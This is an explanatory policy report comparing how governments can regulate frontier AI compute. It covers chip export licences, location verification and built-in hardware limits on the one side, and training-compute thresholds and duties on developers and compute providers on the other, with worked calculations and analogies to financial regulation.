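# Regulating frontier AI compute: controls on chips and workloads compared with rules for developers

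## Chips, workloads and developers: where a rule can attach

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a handful of companies train them on very large numbers of specialised chips. Governments can regulate this work through asset-level or developer-level rules. An asset-level rule, such as a licence requirement for exporting advanced chips, attaches to a chip, a cluster of chips or a workload (a job run on chips), whoever owns or uses it. A developer-level rule, such as a law requiring large AI companies to write safety plans, attaches to a company because of what it is or does as an AI developer. Financial regulators have long written both kinds of rule, some for assets such as bonds and some for banks, so finance offers experience that AI regulation does not yet have.

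### The supply chain

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The standard examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, and one chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for high-end data-centre chips, which excludes the graphics card in a gaming computer. It uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that works as a single system. The chips in a cluster can be in different places, but developers usually concentrate them in one large data centre because communication between distant chips is inefficient.

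Developers use these chips mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, as it is exposed to data. Inference means running the trained model, and each chatbot reply is a small inference job. The same hardware can do both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half inference and half research and training, and reports that in 2024 most of the research and training share went to experiments rather than the final training runs for released models. The single big training run, which is what many legal thresholds measure, therefore accounts for a fairly small part of a frontier developer's chip use over a year.

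Several firms handle a chip before anyone trains a model on it. A designer such as Nvidia designs the chip and pays others to make it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the logic wafers that do the calculating, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data, and TSMC packages the two together. The finished chip often goes next to a server maker. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chip. The servers end up with a compute provider, which owns AI chips and rents out their use, or with a company that keeps them for itself. A developer trains models on these servers. Users are the people and businesses who send the model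 questions or build products on it.

One company can hold several of these positions. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents capacity to outsiders and trains its own models in its DeepMind division. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements count five layers, from hardware to consumer applications, and find only a couple of firms present in all of them, according to a summary in Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, near the application end, lead in building models but own very little of the hardware they use.

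These roles can also overlap. Microsoft rents some computing capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out to its own customers. It also sells access to OpenAI's models on machines that OpenAI does not operate, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treats it as debatable whether that capacity should count as OpenAI's. A statute that imposes a duty on "the operator" of a model would have to specify which company that is in such cases.

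### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose that a compute provider owns 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second (roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic), and rents them all to one developer. Chips in a cluster do not run at full speed, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40% utilisation the cluster delivers

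100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. On this cluster, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3 days. Legislators in California set a threshold at the larger size, and those in the European Union set one at the smaller.

The cluster is large but no longer exceptional. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre with about three times the capacity of this cluster from its competitor xAI.

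The speed of the cluster in the example is a rate, measured in operations per second, while training compute is the total number of operations in a run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an older chip, the Nvidia A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and would execute 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^19. A legal threshold can use either quantity. A threshold on speed covers the provider's cluster as soon as it can run, even if it stands idle, but a threshold on total operations applies only once somebody carries out or plans a large enough run.

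The developer also knows how much computation a job used and what it was for, which the provider may not. From its rental records and the chip's specification, the provider can calculate that 100,000 chips over 29 days could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Those records alone do not show how much of that capacity the developer used, and therefore whether the job passed 10^26 operations. They also do not show whether the job was one training run, a thousand experiments or a month of chatbot traffic.

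### What triggers a rule, who must act, and what the duty concerns

Arguments about "regulating compute" or "regulating companies" often conflate three things: the fact that brings someone under a rule (the trigger), the person or firm that must then act (the duty-holder), and what the duty concerns, such as a shipment, a model or the company's internal procedures. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) draws part of this distinction by separating the trigger of a regulatory regime from its substance, and its main example shows why the distinction is needed.

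One example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added the condition that the computing had cost at least $100 million. The trigger was therefore a fact about a workload, but the two main duties fell on the developer, which would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The European Union's AI Act works similarly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it requires the model's "provider" (roughly what this report calls the developer, not a compute provider) to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model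 and the infrastructure that holds it.

Neither law is purely asset-level or purely developer-level. A 28-day run on the example cluster comes to about 9.7 × 10^25 operations, and a 29-day run to just over 10^26. Under SB 1047, that extra day would have brought the developer under the law, although nothing about the company had changed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would move the trigger to the company as well. They suggest, for instance, a certain amount of annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute. A developer-level trigger can therefore be measured in computing power, which makes "compute-based" a poor label for a law. They would also widen the duties from the properties of particular models to the company's activities as a whole, including how it handles secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by insiders.

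Rules at the other end don't depend on there being a developer. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold for training runs. As Heim and Koessler point out, it also created a separate reporting duty, which applied to anyone who merely possessed a computing cluster above a certain speed.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty-holder | What the duty concerns |
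|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for chips | Chip performance and destination | Exporter | The shipment |
| Cluster reporting, Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Speed of a cluster | Whoever possesses the cluster | Information about the cluster |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Training run above 10^25 FLOP | Developer | The model's risks, incidents and security |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training run above 10^26 FLOP, costing at least $100 million | Developer | Prevention of critical harms |
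| Proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan | Company's yearly spending on AI research or compute | Developer | The company's procedures and activities |

### Capital, reserves and haircuts

Finance has established terms for the same choice. Capital is money that a firm's owners have put in, rather than money it has borrowed. A capital requirement sets the minimum share of funding that must be capital, so that losses fall on the owners before depositors and other lenders. To adjust for risk, bank rules multiply each asset's value by a percentage, called a risk weight, before applying the requirement.

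A bank with $100 of loans and a risk weight of 50% has $50 of risk-weighted assets. If the requirement is 8%, the bank needs $4 of capital and may borrow the other $96. If $3 of the loans go bad, the owners bear the whole loss, but if $6 go bad, the owners lose their $4 and the bank's lenders lose $2. With a risk weight of 100%, the same loans would need $8 of capital.

A reserve requirement is a minimum stock of cash, or of some other resource, that a firm must keep available and may not spend freely. A bank with $100 of deposits and a 10% reserve requirement has to keep $10 in cash or at the central bank. That $10 can be depositors' money. People often confuse reserves with capital, which concerns who funded the bank. A bank can have plenty of capital but too little in reserve, or the reverse.

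A haircut, which works differently from both, is the part of an asset's value that nobody can borrow against. With a 5% haircut, any holder of a $100 bond, whether a bank, an insurer or a hedge fund, can borrow $95 by pledging it and must find the remaining $5 elsewhere.

The two kinds of rule have different effects when the asset changes hands. If the bank sells its loans to an investment fund that no capital rule covers, the $4 requirement ends with the sale. If the bank sells the bond to that fund, the fund can still borrow only $95 against it. How much this matters in practice depends on the evidence on bank rules. Similarly, an asset-level rule would still apply to the 100,000 chips when someone else rented them, whereas a developer-level rule would apply to the developer whichever chips it used.

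Capital rules place a duty on the bank, but the capital required depends partly on the risk weights of the assets it holds. SB 1047 similarly used a property of the workload, the size of a training run, to place a duty on a company.

### Why regulators look to compute

A lender can apply a haircut because it can identify the bond, value it and refuse to lend more. Whether a regulator can do something similar with computing power depends on the chips themselves. In the standard account, Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, credit compute with four useful properties.

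Compute is detectable because large-scale training and deployment often need thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because sellers can withhold physical chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. It is quantifiable because chips can be counted and have known speeds. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon). The argument is that these properties let governments use compute to see who is building what, steer resources towards some projects and away from others, and enforce prohibitions.

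There is very strong evidence that the supply of AI chips is concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI compute. Further up the supply chain, Epoch AI estimates that in the second half of 2025 the four leading US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory and roughly 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers. Most of those wafers go into phones, personal computers and other products. A control on memory or packaging would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while a control on advanced logic would also affect many other products.

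Detectability is more uneven, because a crate of chips is much easier to hide than a data centre with 100,000 of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and the width of that range shows how poorly outsiders can follow chips after sale. Quantification is also imperfect, because counting the operations that went into one model is harder than counting chips. Heim and Koessler, who favour training thresholds, concede that no standard method exists for counting those operations.

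Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute alone does not determine what a model can do, and that specialised systems that need little of it, such as military ones, could still pose major risks. They also acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases their analysis towards finding compute important. Because frontier models are all products of deep learning, this bias does little to weaken the case for frontier rules.

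### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). H100 equivalents compare chips by their specified peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, not by their performance on real jobs.

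These are estimates from company disclosures, analysts' reports and press coverage, and they go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The same five companies are still buying heavily. Their capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

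Compute use looks quite different from compute ownership. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates and 90% ranges for the five leading developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (range) | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Mostly its parent, Google |
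| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were operating, so the five developers probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute. Epoch AI calls its calculation tentative, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were off by a fair amount. Much of the remaining compute ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, or served cloud customers and smaller developers. A rule that applied to every AI chip would cover all of that activity as well as frontier development.

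China's share of AI compute depends partly on whether it is measured by ownership or location. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Location does not identify the user either, because many AI supercomputers are available remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes.

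## Controls on chips: licences, location checks and built-in limits

Governments can control an AI chip through export licences, location checks or limits built into the chip. Export licences are already in force and bind the seller. Location checks also depend on the chip's owner, who must let inspectors in or keep the chip online. The US Congress may soon require some form of location check for exported chips. Built-in limits would slow or stop a chip that lacked fresh permission to run, and they exist mainly as published designs.

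### Export licences

A company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip from the United States to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The duty to get one falls first on the exporter, but it can pass to later holders because the rules also cover re-export to another country and transfer within the country that received the chip.

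BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but each operation has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same.

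Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. A designer could get around a limit on TPP alone by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones and selling them together. The H100's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of just under 20.

Both figures come from the chip's specification, so an exporter can work out before a sale whether it needs a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and places export controls among those governments can use today.

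Until November 2026 the rules mainly covered direct sales to China and to companies based there. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. By January 2026 the Trump administration had also said it would allow direct sales to China of Nvidia's H200, with a 25% payment to the US government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The H200 has the H100's processing speed and more memory. The administration licensed these sales case by case and did not allow them for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. By late November Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, as Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December.

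On 19 November 2026 a BIS rule extended licensing from selling chips to renting out their capacity. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. The threshold can cover one data centre or several linked ones that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

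Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 such chips would take more than a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10^26. Licensing therefore starts far below the scale of frontier training.

Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on the customer as well as the chips. A supplier can send 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway without a licence if a Norwegian company will rent them, but it needs one if the tenant's parent company is in Beijing. The supplier therefore has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre's operator refuses to give this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

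The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a foreign data centre later starts providing that much capacity to a company from one of these countries, its owner or operator must get authorisation from BIS. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

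In addition to the test for data centres, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely points of diversion to China. American companies that receive chips there are exempt, subject to reporting. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between approved companies.

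The November rule formally ended the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the export of some models' weights (their trained parameters). The November rule covers only hardware and closely related software and technology. It is an interim rule, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

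### Three bills in the defence package

BIS wrote these rules and can loosen them. Congress is considering three bills that would put parts of the system into statute: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include all three in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. At that point Congress had not passed the combined bill, and negotiators had not released its text.

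The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the three measures now have a good chance of becoming law. They could still be dropped at a late stage, as the Gain AI Act was in 2025 after a campaign led by Nvidia. That act would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. The White House has been more cooperative this time. It supplied some of the language in the AI Overwatch Act and gave technical comments on the Match Act, but had not endorsed either by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

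The AI Overwatch Act would set chip thresholds in law and limit officials' freedom to grant licences. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the bill, and the committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), the version he offered in June for the House defence bill, divides data-centre chips into two tiers.

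| Tier | Which chips fall in it | Sales to China and other countries of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800 or more; or a lower TPP with a high enough density; or very fast memory or links to other chips | The exporter needs a licence, and Congress gets 30 days' notice |
| Restricted | TPP of 21,000 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 21; or any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the lower tier's processing thresholds | BIS must refuse the licence |

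The H200, with a TPP of about 16,000 and a density just under 20, would stay in the lower tier, where a licence is possible. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, would fall in the upper tier.

Because of the date in the upper tier, BIS would have to refuse a licence for a new Nvidia chip designed for China with a TPP of 15,000, even though it could still license the older and slightly faster H200. This removes the incentive to design new chips that fit just below the 21,000 line, an incentive that fixed thresholds commonly create.

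Before BIS could license a covered chip, it would have to certify to Congress that the buyer does not support a foreign military or intelligence service and that the sale would not leave American customers short of chips. Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution, but the president could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The process would therefore mostly give Congress information and time. The June text would also cancel existing licences for covered chips to countries of concern and suspend new ones until the Commerce Department had sent Congress a strategy on AI competition.

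Mast's text would exempt "trusted" American companies from some licence requirements outside the countries of concern. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, be no more than 10% owned by entities in countries of concern, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A control on chips would therefore depend partly on facts about the company that holds them.

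The final version may differ from the June text. Eastland says the bill that Scott cleared would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The June text did not let officials revise the thresholds until two years after the strategy reached Congress, so negotiators may have shortened the period. Eastland also reports that the bill now contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, which would give the November rule's approach a basis in statute.

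The Match Act would regulate the machines that make chips. US officials would negotiate with allied governments over sales of this equipment to China, then apply US controls to foreign toolmakers. The controls would mainly affect companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Negotiators softened a provision on servicing restricted machines already in China, so these companies would need US permission rather than face an outright ban. Controls on toolmakers can slow the growth of China's own chip production, but they don't affect existing chips.

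### Location verification

A licence depends on what the exporter and buyer say about where the chip is going, and BIS has few ways to check this after the sale. Location verification would give it more. An inspector can visit the data centre and check the chips' serial numbers against a list, a company can attest that it still holds the chips and has kept them secure, or a distant server can send the chip a signal and time the reply.

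Inspections need no new technology, and Ansari rates them as deployable today. The owner must let the inspector in, each visit takes staff time, and the result is valid only for that day. Attestations are cheaper, but their value depends on the company's honesty and record-keeping. The regulator can run timed signals as often as it likes, but the chip's designer must supply suitable software and the owner must keep the chip connected.

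In a timed check, a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time, and another machine can't reply for the chip unless somebody has extracted its key.

The result limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and return, so for a round trip of t milliseconds

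maximum distance = 300 × t ÷ 2 km.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 km from the landmark. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so if the whole route is fibre, the limit is about 1,000 km. A regulator is safer using the larger figure, because an evader could send the signal over a faster route, such as a radio link. Most chips will be much closer to the landmark than either limit, since cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay.

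An owner can delay the reply to make the chip appear further away, but cannot make it appear closer. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The same reply time would prove very little for a landmark in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, that landmark would need a reply within about a millisecond, which leaves hardly any time for network delays and signing the reply. The scheme therefore works best with many landmarks close to the data centres they check.

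Ansari cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that setting up several dozen landmarks for this method and maintaining them over several years would cost less than $1 million. Brass and Aarne also thought existing H100s could support the software. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A hardware version with strong protection against tampering would need research first.

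The chip industry has been much more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the act, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

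Foster has an interest in the bill, he said that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. But a later announcement by Nvidia gives his account some support. On 30 November the company said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. Nvidia would be unlikely to require this if the software could not locate chips at all. It is still unclear how well the software would work against an owner who tried to hide a chip's location, so the association's word "untested" is fair on that point.

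News reports disagree about whether the Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory, partly because the bill has changed. The May 2025 version, reproduced on congress.wiki, would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a lighter version. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that this version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off. Yet The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report from around the start of December, still described a duty on chipmakers to track location. A few days later, Eastland wrote that exported chips would need a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring".

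The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a full text to the House in June, and it supports Eastland's description. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands there. The Commerce Secretary could choose among periodic audits, attestations by companies that the Secretary considers reliable, timed signals, and any other method that shows with enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chip. Officials would have a year after enactment to issue the final rule, and could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and certain other conditions held.

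People familiar with the December negotiations told Eastland that the three bills had changed very little. If the act kept the definition, exporters could comply without any chip reporting its location, provided the Secretary accepted audits or attestations for their sales.

In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office treats exporters as the main parties with duties under the bill. It expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. Ten people cannot inspect data centres all over the world, so BIS would have to depend mostly on what exporters and owners report. Huizenga's text would help by letting the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and demand this information from anyone who designs, sells or guards the chips.

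The June text does not apply to chips in the United States, where most of the AI compute added in recent years is located, including much of what the leading developers use. The act would help BIS find chips smuggled to China, but it would not give regulators any information about training runs in the United States.

### Limits built into the chip

Export licences and location checks deal with who gets a chip and where it goes, while built-in limits would restrict how much it can compute. The simplest is a meter that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters to help engineers find faults and measure performance, but software can access them, and Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

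Ansari describes a more ambitious design by Petrie, in which thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip. Each block controls circuitry that the chip needs to work and holds a usage allowance, the amount of computing the chip may still do.

To get an allowance, a block generates a random number and the owner sends it to a licensing authority. The authority signs a licence that contains the number, and the block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into it. If the signature is valid, the block adds the new allowance, which it counts down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables its piece of circuitry, and the chip stops giving correct results until the owner obtains another licence. The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence.

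If each allowance covered 10^21 operations, a chip averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, like those in the 100,000-chip cluster, would use it up in about 29 days. With one allowance per chip, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations before stopping. The authority could enforce that cap without seeing the developer's code or data. But the cap would apply to every kind of work, so a month of chatbot traffic would use up the allowance just as a training run would. To restrict only training, the authority would need information about the workload that a simple meter does not record.

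The blocks would take up little of the chip. Petrie puts each one at about 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would therefore need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add 0.5%, which is consistent with the less than 1% that Ansari reports. The estimate assumes that the share of transistors equals the share of area, and Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is too few once designers add protection against attacks that read the secret key from power use or disturb the voltage. Even if each block had to be four times as large, the total would be only 2%, so silicon area is not the main obstacle.

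Another version of expiring licences would slow the chip down instead of disabling it. In a scheme from RAND, a research organisation, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance once its licence ran out. Intel On Demand, the commercial precedent, lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they already own.

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) is a design that places a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. All instructions and data pass through this processor on their way to and from the chip. It could count the operations in a particular training run, record which data the developer used and produce signed evidence for a regulator. By accounting for everything the chip did, it could also support a claim that the chip had not performed some kind of work. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and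 could permanently disable the chip.

One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but if an attacker gets through it, the whole system fails. Ansari also found no published estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a second processor. The slowdown could decide whether developers accept the design, because chips in a large cluster exchange data constantly.

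Physical attacks are a serious problem for all these designs, because the owner has the chip and can take as long as it likes to attack it. Ansari argues that the protection need not be perfect. A commercial company will probably not alter its chips if tampering costs more than complying. A government laboratory could defeat the protection on a few chips, but repeating the work on thousands would be impractical. For use between countries, Ansari recommends designs in which tampering leaves visible traces that inspectors can find later.

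Ansari rates methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement on four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering work remains. "Requires R&D" means that an idea is plausible but has no prototype, and "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it. The table gives the ratings for the controls most relevant to chips.

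| Control | Who has to act | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Exporter | Currently deployable |
| Inspections | Owner, inspector | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Manufacturers, sellers, owners | Near-term |
| Timed location checks in software | Designer, owner | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Designer, owner | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Designer | Requires R&D |
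| Off-switches and expiring licences | Designer, owner, licensing authority | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor | Designer, owner | Requires R&D |
| Limits on fast links between chips | Designer | Speculative |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Owner, approving parties | Speculative |

Ansari based these ratings on a review of published work, without building or testing any of the hardware, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Companies may have made more progress in private. The overall ordering is still convincing because the controls near the top use existing laws, staff and software, while most of those near the bottom need new chips.

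Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely. If the work began in January 2027, such controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

The political obstacles may be as large as the technical ones. Whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's data centres, and few governments would buy chips on those terms. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of governments should share this power, but nobody has worked out the details. Huizenga's text avoids the issue by stating that it does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches or other mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning. Foster wants to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose licences to operate advanced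 chips, with a system to verify a chip's licence before it could connect.

### Chips already sold

Built-in limits have to go in at the factory, so they would not affect any chip sold before they were ready. How much this matters depends on how fast the stock grows. If the installed total grows about 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales of computing power have recently, after four years it will be

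2.5^4 ≈ 39

times as large, and the chips installed today will account for 1/39 of it, or about 3%. With growth of only 1.5-fold a year, the old chips would still make up about a fifth.

Three per cent of the total would still be a lot of computing power. Even 1% of the H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 would be about 120,000, slightly more than the 100,000-chip cluster, and anyone who gathered that many in one place could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days. Frontier training runs would probably be much larger by then, so the old chips might not match the leading models. They could still train models at least as large as those that today's thresholds cover, and better algorithms would let a developer get more out of each operation.

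The calculation also assumes that every new chip has built-in limits from today, but developing those limits would take at least 18 months, according to the estimate Ansari cites. If the stock of unrestricted chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about four times today's after 18 months and 39 times after four years, though shortages of electricity or factory capacity may well slow growth before then.

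Some of these chips will wear out, and many owners will replace theirs sooner because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. But an owner who wanted to avoid the limits would have a reason to keep the old chips running. Governments would need other ways to control those chips, such as inspections, legal duties or location software, which some existing chips can run. The November rule already places a legal duty on foreign data centres whose installed chips start to serve the wrong customers.

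## Controls on workloads: training thresholds and duties on compute providers

A rule about workloads can apply to chips of any age, unlike a built-in limit, because it concerns the job a chip is doing. The best-known rule of this kind is the training-compute threshold. Applying it requires someone to count the operations used in training, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to undercount. Several proposals therefore also give duties to compute providers, which already record how long each customer uses their chips.

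### Counting the operations in a training run

A developer can count the operations from the model or from the hardware. For language models, a common approximation is

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data would need

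6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware method uses the cluster's speed and the length of the run. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000-chip cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so it would train this model in just under 28 days.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting training compute from the model, which a developer can do before training starts. Counting from the hardware requires no knowledge of the model, so an outsider such as the compute provider could use that method to check the developer's figure.

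### Compute as a first filter

Legislators want to regulate models that could do serious harm, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Training compute gives an early indication of how much harm a model might do. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. A model with lower loss is usually more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more damage if someone misuses it or if it behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

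Each step in this argument is imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, even though they favour using it.

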